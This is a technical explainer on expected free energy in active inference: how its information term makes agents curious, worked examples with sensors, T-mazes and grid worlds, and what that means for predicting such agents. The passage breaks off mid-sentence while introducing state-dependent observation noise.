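# Expected free energy's epistemic term and the predictability of curious agents

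## Curious agents and what it means to predict them

Active inference is a theory of how biological and artificial agents perceive and act. It began in neuroscience, and engineers have since used it to build artificial agents. In this theory, an agent perceives by fitting a probabilistic model to its observations, and it acts by choosing plans with low *expected free energy*. A plan's expected free energy is lower when its likely outcomes better match the agent's preferences and when the agent expects to learn more along the way. Because learning counts for its own sake, these agents are curious and will sometimes give up a little progress towards a goal to find something out.

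*BRAIN* (2026) presents a design for running mobile networks by active inference. The controller divides capacity among "slices", virtual shares of the network that each carry their own traffic. When it is uncertain about a slice's condition, it may allocate capacity there just to test whether throughput improves. Someone who knew only that the controller should keep traffic moving might find this allocation hard to explain.

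An agent that acts partly to learn will do things that its goal alone does not explain. Can anyone predict what it will do or, if not, at least what it will never do?

### Hidden states and beliefs

An agent is about to make tea with milk that has been open in the fridge for some days. It cannot see whether the milk is fresh or sour. The milk's condition is a *hidden state*, a fact about the world that the agent can only infer. The agent receives an *observation*, in this case a smell. Its *generative model* is its probabilistic account of how hidden states change under its actions and produce observations. In this model, sour milk might smell off nine times in ten, and fresh milk one time in ten because of other things in the fridge.

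The agent's *belief* is its current probability distribution over hidden states. The word implies nothing about consciousness; a short table of numbers will do. Say the agent starts with a 20% probability that the milk is sour. It sniffs, and the milk smells off. *Bayesian updating* turns the old belief into a new one:

$$P(s\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid s)\,P(s)}{P(o)}$$

Here *s* is the hidden state, *o* is the observation, and *P(o)* is the overall probability of that observation, which is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The new probability of sour milk is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. If the milk had smelled fine, the probability would have fallen below 3%.

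The standard mathematical frame for problems like this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Smith, Friston and Whyte (2022), in *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data*, describe the POMDP version of active inference as increasingly popular. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, defines a POMDP as having sets of states, actions and observations, a starting distribution over states, and a reward function with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It also specifies how likely each next state is, given the present state and action, and how likely each observation is in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

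Since the agent never sees the state itself, it would seem to need a memory of everything it has ever done and observed. A well-known result spares it the trouble. The Bayesian belief *b* already contains everything in that history that matters for choosing well, and the agent can update it one step at a time:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;P(o'\mid s')\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the action *a*, and the factor in front reweights the result by the new observation *o′*. As Wei points out, the only random part of this step is which observation arrives. Anyone who has the agent's model, its old belief and its latest observation can therefore compute its new belief exactly.

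Active inference keeps this machinery but replaces the reward with a *preference distribution*, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent favours. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes the resulting loop. The agent runs its model forward over possible futures, scores each available action, takes one with a low score, and then updates its belief from what its sensors return. The agent uses observations only to correct its belief, and it chooses actions based on that belief, so the same smell can lead to pouring on Monday and to a trip to the shop on Thursday.

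In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximise a numerical reward, a *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states or beliefs. Active inference papers often use "policy" for a fixed sequence of actions, which Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call a *plan*. The distinction is worth keeping because only a policy shows how an agent would use what it observes. For example, "sniff, then pour" is a plan, while "sniff, then pour if it smells fine" is a policy that gives the agent a reason to sniff. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) likewise points out that expected free energy in its standard form scores fixed sequences and does not itself represent how later choices would depend on later observations. An agent can compensate by replanning at every step,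 so a forecaster who reads the current best-scoring plan from the agent's memory may find that the agent has dropped it one observation later.

### Measuring what there is to learn

To say how curious an agent is, one needs a unit of information. The starting point is the *surprise* of an observation, −ln *P(o)*, which grows as the observation becomes less probable. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* illustrates it with an elephant in an office. *Entropy* is the average surprise of a distribution, and so measures how uncertain it is overall:

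$$H[P]=-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. The belief that the milk is 20% likely to be sour has an entropy of 0.50 nats. An even split between fresh and sour has 0.69 nats, the maximum for two possibilities, and certainty has zero.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

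It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Comparing the agent's belief after the bad smell with its belief before gives 0.57 nats, a large shift. Yet the entropy of the belief rose from 0.50 to 0.62. The agent has learned something but is less sure than before, because the smell contradicted what it had thought likely.

On average this cannot happen. *Mutual information* is the reduction in entropy that an observation brings on average, before anyone knows which observation it will be:

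$$I(s;o)=H[P(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{P(o)}\big[H[P(s\mid o)]\big]$$

It also equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from old belief to new. The sniff has a 26% chance of producing a 0.57-nat shift and a 74% chance of producing a 0.14-nat shift, or about 0.25 nats on average. One sniff should therefore remove, on average, half of the agent's uncertainty. The agent can calculate this average before opening the carton, so it can use it in planning.

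Mutual information also distinguishes informative observations from merely unpredictable ones. If an agent has a blocked nose and any milk smells off to it half the time at random, the smell has the highest possible entropy but zero mutual information with the milk's condition. Mutual information depends on the agent's beliefs as well as the carton, so an agent that drank from the same carton a minute ago has almost nothing to learn from sniffing it. An onlooker who does not know what the agent already believes cannot tell how strongly the carton will attract it.

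### Two free energies

Active inference grew out of the free energy principle, a theory of self-organising systems developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) traces this history. The principle treats such systems as if they were carrying out statistical inference by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. In early versions of active inference, actions minimised that same quantity moment by moment. Later versions added planning over longer periods and a new quantity, expected free energy, which Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, split into a part for preferred outcomes and a part for information.

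*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) presents the theory as following from statistical physics, and separates this principle from the hypothesis that brains implement it in a particular way. An engineer can program an agent to minimise expected free energy even if both claims are false, and a forecast of that agent depends on the program.

*Variational free energy* scores a belief against an observation that the agent already has. For a candidate belief *Q(s)* it is

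$$F=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ln Q(s)-\ln P(o,s)\big]=D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\big]-\ln P(o)$$

The last term is the surprise of the observation, and the divergence cannot be negative, so *F* is never lower than the surprise. The two are equal when the belief matches the exact Bayesian answer. If the agent smells sour milk and keeps its old belief of 20%, *F* is 1.86 nats; if it updates to 69%, *F* falls to 1.35, the surprise of the smell. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer directly in a problem this small, but in large models that answer is too hard to compute, and minimising *F* over a manageable family of beliefs gives an approximation.

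Updating beliefs cannot take *F* below 1.35, because changing a belief does not change the milk. *Deep temporal models and active inference* concludes that only action can reduce surprise itself. Plans are therefore scored by their *expected free energy*, which depends on observations that the agent has yet to make. It equals minus a plan's pragmatic value (how well the outcomes fit the agent's preferences) minus its epistemic value (the information the plan should yield).

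Millidge and colleagues show that expected free energy differs from a direct extension of variational free energy into the future. Variational free energy includes a penalty, called *complexity*, for moving a belief far from where it was before. Extending the formula directly keeps this penalty, so the agent pursues its preferences while learning as little as it can. In expected free energy the same term has the opposite sign, so the agent seeks information. Millidge and colleagues conclude that this drive is there "by construction".

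Defenders of the usual form partly agree. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, allow that other functionals are possible and keep this one because it produces the curious behaviour they set out to model. Nuijten and colleagues have since derived planning by expected free energy from the minimisation of a single variational free energy. To do this, they add "epistemic priors" to the generative model, which are extra factors chosen to raise the probability of informative plans. This answers the complaint that planning and perception follow different rules, but the curiosity still comes from priors that the designer added.

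Designers can remove an agent's curiosity, but this does not necessarily make the agent easier to predict. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) reports simulations of an agent trying to discover a hidden rule. The researchers removed the information terms from its expected free energy one after another. Without the term for telling whole models apart, the agent still could not decide between two plausible hypotheses after 32 trials. With no information terms at all, it acted at random, and its observations gave almost no reason to favour any model.

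### Four senses of prediction

"Can anyone predict this agent?" runs together at least four different requests.

An *inside forecast* uses the agent's generative model, preferences and current belief to predict its next action, or the odds of each action. Often it can give only the odds, because many of these agents draw their plans at random, with lower expected free energy making a plan more likely. The agent's *precision* is how strongly it favours the best plan.

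An *outside forecast* predicts the same target using only the agent's past behaviour. Someone observing an animal or a commercial product is usually in this position.

An *exploration bound* is an upper limit on how long the agent will explore, or on how much reward it will lose by exploring, and doesn't predict individual actions. Friston and colleagues claimed in 2015 that the agent maximises epistemic value until no information gain remains, then turns to its preferences. This claim describes the order of events, but a bound requires a limit on the number of steps spent exploring.

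An *avoidance guarantee* is a promise that the agent will never enter a given state, whatever else it does. For example, the tea drinker may sniff the milk any number of times, but it must never pour sour milk into the cup.

A small simulated world is enough to distinguish these. Sajid and colleagues placed agents on a frozen lake represented by a three-by-three grid. One square holds a goal and another a hole, and the agent knows the two locations but not which one holds the goal. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has made 15 moves. The main agent had a preference of +4 nats for the reward and −4 for the penalty, so the reward was about 3,000 times as probable as the penalty under its preference distribution.

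In one experiment the researchers swapped goal and hole without warning at episode 21, and four more times before episode 500. By episode 20 the agent was heading reliably for the goal. At the swap its score dropped to zero because the square it had learned to seek now held the hole. An inside forecast would have predicted that move correctly, since the agent still believed the goal was in the old square. A guarantee that the agent would avoid holes, based on its strong dislike of them, would have failed on the same move. One episode later the agent had inferred the swap and changed course, so an outside forecast based on the previous twenty or so episodes would have been wrong. The agent's average score of 98.9 out of 100 is about what it would get if it lost one episode per swap.

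A second agent had no preferences. It ended in the hole about as often as at the goal, because finding either one reveals where the other is. Someone with full access to its model and belief could have explained this perfectly and still predicted where it would end up no better than a coin toss. Predictions would be no better once the agent had learned the layout. According to the paper, its movements should then lose their purpose over time, because it has nothing left to find out and nothing it prefers.

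Curiosity can make an agent's past behaviour a misleading guide to what it will do next. With its preferences removed, an agent learning which observations each square produces covered the unvisited squares without going back over old ones, and in later episodes it took new routes. A forecaster who expected it to repeat itself would have been wrong because it had already visited those squares. Other agents learned their preferences from whatever kept happening to them. Some fell into the hole repeatedly, came to prefer it, and after a handful of trials went straight there. Those agents were very easy to forecast from the outside, but their behaviour was what a designer would have wanted to rule out.

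Another agent disliked the hole and was indifferent to everything else. Since either square might hold the hole, it avoided both and never reached the goal. Across 100 simulated agents with 100 episodes each, none fell in, the average score was zero, and the average episode ran to the full 15 moves. Only this limit, set by the experimenters, stopped the agent from wandering longer. The results don't guarantee that such an agent will never fall in, which would require an argument that also covers runs nobody has simulated.

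## How expected free energy rewards information

For one future step of a plan π, the formula for expected free energy, *G*, is

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi)-\ln T(o,s)\big]$$

Here *Q(s | π)* is the agent's forecast of the hidden state if it follows the plan. Multiplying this by *P(o | s)*, the chance of each observation in each state, gives *Q(o, s | π)*, a joint forecast of states and observations. The formula averages over this joint forecast. *T(o, s)* is the *target distribution*, which extends the agent's preferences to states and observations together. If the plan has several steps, the agent adds up *G* over them.

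The information term in expected free energy, which is the part that resembles curiosity, appears only when one splits the target distribution into two factors. There are two ways to split it.

### Two readings of one formula

A designer can state preferences over outcomes, *T(o)*, and let Bayes' rule fill in the states. The target distribution is then *T(o)* multiplied by *Q(s | o, π)*, the belief that the agent would hold after observing *o*. Substituting this into the formula and grouping the terms gives

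$$\begin{aligned}G(\pi)&=\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi)-\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln T(o)\big]\\&=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln T(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}\end{aligned}$$

Epistemic value is the mutual information between observation and state. This term and the preference term are both in nats, so one nat of either offsets one nat of the other. To gain one nat of information, the agent will accept an outcome up to 2.7 times less probable under its preferences.

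The designer can instead state preferences over states, *T(s)*, and assume that each state produces observations in the usual way. The target distribution is then *T(s)P(o | s)*, and

$$\begin{aligned}G(\pi)&=\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi)-\ln T(s)-\ln P(o\mid s)\big]\\&=\underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,T(s)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}H\big[P(o\mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}\end{aligned}$$

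*Risk* here is the distance between where the agent expects to end up and where it prefers to be. *Ambiguity* is how unpredictable the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state. Ambiguity is high in fog and low in good light, so an agent that minimises it prefers places where its sensors work well.

Millidge and colleagues call the two factorisations mathematically equivalent, but De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, in the 2025 version of the paper on epistemic priors, call the results distinct cost functions. The equivalence holds only if the target distribution and the agent's forecast agree about what each observation implies about the state, so that *T(s | o)* equals *Q(s | o, π)*. If they disagree, and the outcome preferences are those that the state preferences imply, the second reading exceeds the first by the average divergence between the two beliefs, which is never negative.

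No such condition is needed if risk compares forecast and preferred *outcomes*. Risk plus ambiguity then always equals minus pragmatic value minus epistemic value, because epistemic value is mutual information, which is the entropy of the observations minus their ambiguity.

### A sensor that is right nine times in ten

Take two hypotheses, A and B, that the agent thinks equally likely, and a sensor that names the true one 90% of the time. The agent's uncertainty before looking is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Whichever hypothesis the sensor names, the agent will then believe it with probability 0.9, and the entropy of that belief is

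$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325$$

The first look is therefore worth 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, or about 0.37.

Now say the sensor named A and the agent considers a second look. The chance that the sensor names A again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In that case the agent's belief in A rises to 0.81/0.82, or 0.988, with an entropy of 0.066. With probability 0.18 the sensor names B, the two readings cancel, and the agent is back at even odds with 0.693 nats of uncertainty. The second look is worth

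$$0.325-(0.82\times0.066+0.18\times0.693)=0.146$$

or about 0.15 nats. If the second reading does contradict the first, a third look is worth 0.37 again. The attraction of the sensor falls on average, but it can jump back up in any particular run.

The ambiguity term does not measure the agent's curiosity. Ambiguity is 0.325 nats for both looks because it depends on the sensor, which has not changed, so this term alone would suggest that the agent finds both looks equally attractive. If the agent is indifferent between the two readings, the looks differ in their risk over outcomes, which rises from zero to 0.22 as the next reading becomes easier to guess.

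The two readings can give quite different scores for the same action. If the agent would prefer A to be true with probability 0.9 and currently assigns it 0.5, a look scores 0.59 nats with risk over outcomes and 0.84 nats with risk over states. A forecaster therefore has to know which of the two objectives the programmer used.

Millidge and colleagues point out that the usual derivation treats the steps of a multi-step plan as independent of each other. An agent that follows it exactly scores both looks in a two-look plan against its present belief, at 0.37 nats each. The total of 0.74 nats is more than the 0.69 nats of uncertainty the agent started with, and the correct total is 0.51. Such an agent overrates plans that gather the same information twice, at least until it takes the first look and scores its options again.

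### Learning about the state and learning about the world

So far the agent has known how accurate its sensor is. When it doesn't, the accuracy becomes a *parameter*, θ, which is a fixed feature of the world that it can learn. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues write epistemic value in this case as a sum of two gains:

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}\big[Q(\theta\mid s,o)\,\|\,Q(\theta\mid s)\big]$$

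The first is *state information gain* and the second is *parameter information gain*, which active inference papers usually call *novelty*.

The tea drinker can gain one kind of information without the other. Suppose it suspects a cold and thinks its nose is equally likely to be sound, and right 90% of the time, or blocked, and right half the time. It sniffs a carton that it already knows is sour. It can learn nothing about the milk, so state information gain is zero. But a sound nose is more likely than a blocked one to detect the sourness, so the sniff is expected to provide 0.10 nats of information about the nose. An onlooker who assumed that curiosity meant finding out about the milk could not explain the sniff.

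An agent can have something new to learn about a carton of milk every morning because milk spoils, but a parameter doesn't change, so the agent doesn't need to relearn what it has already learned about it.

### The T-maze

Removing either half of *G* leaves an older theory of choice. An agent without epistemic value maximises expected utility, while one without preferences follows Bayesian optimal design, choosing actions only for the information they provide. In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) simulated both of these agents and one that used the full *G* in the same maze.

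A mouse starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with cheese in the left or right arm. A cue in the lower arm reveals which arm is correct. The mouse has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm once it has entered. The correct arm delivers the cheese 98% of the time. The agents with preferences valued finding the cheese at +6 nats, choosing wrongly at −6 and everything else at zero. Each agent played 50 trials and began every one believing the two arms were equally likely to be correct, because the researchers had removed its ability to learn between trials.

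The agent that minimised expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese in all 50 trials. The agent that sought only information also went to the cue, but then stayed there or wandered back to the centre, since it had nothing more to find out. On the first trial, the expected-utility agent waited at the centre and then entered the arm without the cheese. In later trials it was equally likely to start by waiting or by visiting the cue, and after waiting it might go anywhere.

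Either arm offers +6 or −6 with equal probability, so its expected value is zero, the same as standing still. The cue adds 0.69 nats of information, which is much smaller than the preference of 6 but enough to decide between plans that are otherwise tied. Curiosity made this agent *easier* to forecast, because anyone who knew where the cheese was could have predicted both of its moves.

This is weaker evidence against expected utility than it may appear, because the agent compared only fixed sequences of moves. "Cue, then left" also averages zero if the mouse must go left whatever the cue shows. An agent that compared policies could consider visiting the cue and then going where it points. That plan is worth about 5.8 nats, so the agent would visit the cue even without curiosity.

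The researchers awarded 5 points for reaching the cheese by way of the cue, 10 for going straight to it and −10 for missing it. The curious agent accumulated a high score, but the cheese was in the left arm in 46 of the 50 trials. A mouse that always went left would be expected to score over 400 points, against at most 250 for the curious one. Visiting the cue was sensible for an agent that thought the odds were even on every trial, and the experimenters had ensured that it would keep believing this.

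### Does the drive follow from free energy?

Reinforcement learning researchers often add a bonus for exploration to an agent's reward. Advocates of active inference have long claimed that their theory produces a drive to explore without an added bonus. Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the usual argument. According to the free energy principle, everything about an organism, including whatever determines its plans, changes to minimise free energy. An organism that expected to follow plans with high free energy would contradict this principle. It must therefore expect to minimise free energy in the future, and since it has not yet observed the future, it minimises *expected* free energy.

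The argument needs a definition of the free energy of a future moment. Variational free energy uses the belief that the agent holds *after* an observation, and carrying this over to a future step gives what Millidge and colleagues call the *free energy of the future*:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln T(o,s)\big]$$

The only change from *G* is that the updated belief *Q(s | o, π)* has replaced the earlier belief *Q(s | π)*. The average difference between their logarithms is the expected information gain, so

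$$G(\pi)=\mathrm{FEF}(\pi)-\text{expected information gain}$$

The definition of *G* already subtracts the information gain. Millidge and colleagues add that the free energy of the future keeps a property that gives variational free energy its purpose. It is an upper limit on expected surprise, measured against the agent's preferences, so lowering it pushes surprise down. When the agent's inferences are accurate, *G* lies below expected surprise, and the agent can lower *G* by learning something without making its preferred outcomes more likely.

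Their conclusion that this extension actively discourages learning depends on how they split the target distribution. They attach the preferences to the probability of an outcome given a state, which leaves an explicit penalty on information gain. If one instead splits it as in the first reading of *G*, the updated beliefs cancel and only minus pragmatic value remains, so the agent is indifferent to information. Neither version rewards learning, which is enough for their main point.

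Their own proposal, the *free energy of the expected future*, is the divergence between the future that the agent forecasts and the one that it prefers:

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi)=D_{KL}\big[Q(o,s\mid\pi)\,\|\,T(o,s)\big]$$

This objective does contain the information term, and it becomes variational free energy once the observation arrives, so it can cover both perception and planning. It equals *G* minus ambiguity. Millidge and colleagues regard removing ambiguity as a second incentive to explore, because the agent no longer avoids states with unpredictable observations, and they suggest using the objective as a direct replacement for *G*.

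The replacement has a drawback, which the sensor example illustrates. Suppose an agent is indifferent among the possible readings and can choose between the 90% sensor and a coin toss. Under *G* the sensor scores 0.33 and the coin 0.69, so the agent chooses the sensor for its lower score. Under the replacement both score zero, because the coin's greater unpredictability offsets its lack of information. The two objectives can therefore produce different behaviour even though they have the same information term.

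*Active inference and artificial reasoning* offers another defence of *G*. It traces the form of *G* to the path-integral version of the free energy principle, which concerns whole trajectories of a system, and presents planning as the result of placing prior probabilities on those trajectories. Millidge and colleagues, who analysed only models with discrete time steps, had already allowed that the original continuous-time physics might supply a principled origin for exploration.

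In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues collected four formulations of *G* from the literature and asked whether all four could be derived from one definition. The first is risk over states plus ambiguity, and the second is risk over outcomes plus ambiguity. The third is negative information gain minus pragmatic value, and the fourth combines the entropy of future states with an "expected energy".

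Starting from risk over outcomes, they could recover all four formulations by assuming that the target distribution links states to observations exactly as the agent's model does. By the argument above, this assumption makes risk over states an upper limit on risk over outcomes, with equality only under the further condition on beliefs. But they found no rigorous justification for starting from risk over outcomes. There is a justification for starting from risk over states, but starting there yields only two of the formulations, and not the one that explicitly rewards information.

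The assumption about the target distribution also restricts what an agent can prefer. If a sensor is right 90% of the time, no distribution over states produces the reading "A" more than 90% of the time, so an agent cannot prefer to see "A" 99% of the time without violating the assumption. The mouse's preferences in the T-maze do violate it. They make cheese more than 160,000 times as probable as a miss, a gap of 12 nats, while the odds of cheese in the maze are never better than 49 to 1. The simulation still runs because the form with risk over outcomes does not need the restriction, but one cannot also describe the mouse as minimising risk over states plus ambiguity.

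### Putting the drive in by hand

The epistemic priors that De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues added to the generative model in 2025 are three in number. The first favours plans that keep many future states open. The second favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about parameters. With these in place, they proved that

$$F[q]=\mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}\big[G(\pi)\big]+\text{complexity}$$

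where *q* is the agent's distribution over plans, states, observations and parameters. An agent that minimises *F* lowers the expected free energy of its plans, but it also pays a cost for moving its beliefs away from its model. Its choices therefore need not match those of an agent that minimises *G* alone.

In the revised paper, Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors to make *G* appear, rather than choosing them as intuitive preferences. The priors also depend on *q*, the distribution the agent is trying to find, so the calculation has to be repeated until the two agree.

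The 2025 version was purely conceptual, and the revision added experiments. In 200 runs of a T-maze, agents with the epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward every time. Two comparison agents without these priors never visited the cue, and they found the reward 48% and 52% of the time.

A second maze had unreliable movement and a safe exit with a small reward. The agent with epistemic priors again visited the cue every time. A standard active inference agent, which scored fixed plans, visited it only 66% of the time, although its objective also rewarded information. The researchers explain that this agent could not account for its future ability to react to what it saw. So how strongly an agent seeks information depends on whether it scores fixed plans or policies that can react to observations, as well as on whether its objective includes the epistemic term.

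In a third environment, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door. Agents with and without the epistemic priors both succeeded 89% of the time, but took an average of about 31 steps with the priors and 27 without. The agent would come across the key and door just by moving around, and there was no separate cue to consult. Nuijten and colleagues describe the priors as necessary and sufficient for information-gathering. Their results support this for the planners they compared, but an agent that evaluates policies over its own future beliefs can seek information for the sake of reward alone.

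*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) recast the epistemic priors as a set of entropy terms added to an ordinary objective. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, developed this into an exact identity. For each time step, the priors add

$$2H[o_t\mid s_t,\theta]-H[s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t]-H[o_t\mid s_t]$$

One of the two copies of the first entropy penalises ambiguity. The other combines with the last term to give the negative of the parameter information gain. The middle term favours actions that leave several next states possible.

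These terms are still not enough for good planning. An agent that infers its actions by assuming it will reach its goal tends to assume that luck will help. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues therefore add another entropy term, from work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which penalises plans that rely on lucky transitions. They describe designing a planner as a "three-way modeling choice". The designer picks a generative model, decides which quantities the agent controls, infers or observes, and picks the entropy terms, which contain everything specific to active inference.

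They then removed terms and ran each version for 1,000 episodes in three small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, a scanning action makes all later observations of the ice more accurate. In RockSample, the agent can check whether a rock is good before sampling it, or leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan makes its observations more accurate for only one step.

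| Planner | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: average reward | Wumpus World: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added terms | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Correction for luck only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Correction for luck, plus the term for open next states | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without parameter information gain | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

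The fourth row shows why it matters which kind of information an agent values. The planner in that row avoids ambiguity, so it learned to scan on the frozen lake, where scanning improves all its later observations. In RockSample, a check improves only the agent's knowledge of one rock. Without parameter information gain, the planner walked straight to the exit, as did all the others except the full version, which retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks. The fourth-row planner also used a cruder method of calculation, so the missing term may not account for the whole difference.

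As in the T-maze, the planners without an information term could not account for how an observation would improve later choices. The table therefore probably overstates how much adding the term would help a planner that can.

### Turning curiosity up, down or off

An engineer could delete the information term even if physics required it of living things. What the dispute bears on is whether its usual weight has any special standing. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues describe expected free energy as striking the Bayes-optimal balance between goals and information, given the agent's preferences. If the term is there by definition, that balance is one setting among many, and a designer can write

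$$G_\lambda(\pi)=-\text{pragmatic value}-\lambda\times\text{epistemic value}$$

where λ is the *curiosity weight*. Setting λ to 1 recovers *G* and setting it to zero leaves expected utility. A designer can also give state and parameter information gain separate weights, or drop one of them. None of this matters in a model where every plan yields the same information, since the term then cannot affect which plan scores best.

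Even designers who never write down a curiosity weight λ set one implicitly when they choose the scale of the log-preferences. Halving every log-preference affects the ranking of plans in the same way as doubling λ. Choosing ±6 for the mouse therefore also helped set how curious it would be.

In the sensor example, the weight λ affects how precisely an observer can predict the number of looks. Suppose each look reduces the agent's pragmatic value by 0.25 nats, and the agent looks again whenever the next look is worth more than that. With λ at 0.5, the first look is worth 0.18, so the agent never looks. With λ at 1, it looks exactly once, because the first look is worth 0.37 and the second 0.15. With λ at 2, the second look is worth 0.29, so the agent continues until one hypothesis is two readings ahead. It looks twice in 82% of runs, four times in 15%, and six or more times in the remaining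 3%. An observer who knows the program and the weight can predict the number of looks with certainty when λ is 0.5 or 1, but can give only the odds when λ is 2.

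## When the information term changes a choice and when it fades

The curiosity weight λ can't change an agent's choice if every plan is equally informative, however large λ is. This happens in one of the most common families of models in engineering.

### When every plan is equally informative

In a *linear-Gaussian* model, the hidden state is a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a boat, and every source of uncertainty has the shape of a bell curve. The state *x* and the observation *o* follow

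$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad o_t=Cx_t+v_t$$

*A*, *B* and *C* are fixed matrices, *u* is the action, *w* is a random disturbance, and *v* is sensor noise with covariance *R*. (Covariance extends variance to several numbers at once.) Actions in this model are *additive*, meaning that they shift the state by a known amount and change nothing else.

The agent's belief is a bell curve too. Its mean is the agent's best estimate and its covariance Σ measures the agent's uncertainty. Engineers update such beliefs with a standard method called the Kalman filter. An additive action moves the mean but leaves the covariance alone, just as motoring ten metres north makes a navigator neither more nor less sure of where the boat is. The expected information gain from the next observation is

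$$I(x;o)=\tfrac12\ln\det\!\big(C\Sigma C^{\top}+R\big)-\tfrac12\ln\det R$$

where Σ is the covariance just before the observation. The predicted mean doesn't appear in this formula, and the mean is the only thing the agent's actions can move.

In a simple example, the state is a single number, and *A*, *B*, *C*, *R* and the variance of the disturbance all equal 1. If the agent's belief starts with a variance of 1, the disturbance raises it to 2, and the next observation provides ½ ln 3, or 0.55, nats of information. The observation after that provides 0.49 nats, and the amount soon settles at 0.48, because the disturbance keeps putting back the uncertainty that the sensor removes. At every step, the amount is the same whether the agent stays where it is or moves two units or two thousand, so its curiosity never affects what it does.

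In *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021) proved the general result that curiosity doesn't affect which plan an agent chooses in these models. Expected free energy equals risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, and here ambiguity depends only on the sensor noise *R*, so it is the same for every plan and only risk differs. The agent therefore chooses actions that bring the forecast of outcomes close to the preferred distribution, an older method known as KL control, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. One can forecast such an agent from its current estimate and its preferences alone.

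The result surprised people because many had assumed that minimising expected free energy always makes an agent explore. Koudahl and colleagues then looked at an agent that seeks *only* information. They gave it four additive actions, which differed in how far and how precisely they pushed the state. A push of 10 units was no more informative than a push of 1, but precision did matter. By their formula, the more precise pushes were worth 1.39 nats and the less precise ones 1.79. An agent seeking only information would therefore choose a less precise push, because the observation that follows has more uncertainty to remove.

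The effect is stronger with *multiplicative* actions, which select the matrix *A* and so stretch or shrink both the state and the agent's uncertainty about it. In a second experiment, the agent could multiply its state by 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The same formula gives 0.70, 1.10, 4.62 and 9.21 nats, so the agent should always choose the largest multiplier. This is a kind of exploration, but the agent learns more from the next observation only because it first made itself more uncertain.

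Koudahl and colleagues conclude that linear-Gaussian agents with the full objective "do not exhibit epistemic drives under any circumstances". This is right for additive actions of equal precision, but it seems too strong for multiplicative ones. In one of their set-ups, the agent's estimate is 1 in each of two dimensions, it prefers readings around 3 with a variance of 3, and it can multiply its state by 1, 2, 3 or 4. If all the noise has a variance of 1, multiplying by 1 and multiplying by 2 have the same pragmatic value, because doubling brings the agent closer to its goal but makes the outcome less certain. An agent without curiosity could choose either, but the information gains are 1.10 and 1.79 nats, so an agent that minimises expected free energy doubles. Ambiguity is indeed constant here, but information gain still varies between the actions because the part of it that varies is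 inside the risk term.

### A sensor that works better in some places

To explain why an agent might seek information, Koudahl and colleagues describe a robot in an arena where strong winds disturb its sensor. The robot should prefer the calm areas, where its measurements are better, if its goal is to reduce its uncertainty. But their linear-Gaussian model can't represent this arena because the model's sensor noise *R* is the same everywhere.

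Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, changes only this assumption. In this preprint from July 2026, the noise depends on the state, as it does for a camera in the dark or a radio receiver far from its transmitter. Take the one-dimensional model above and set

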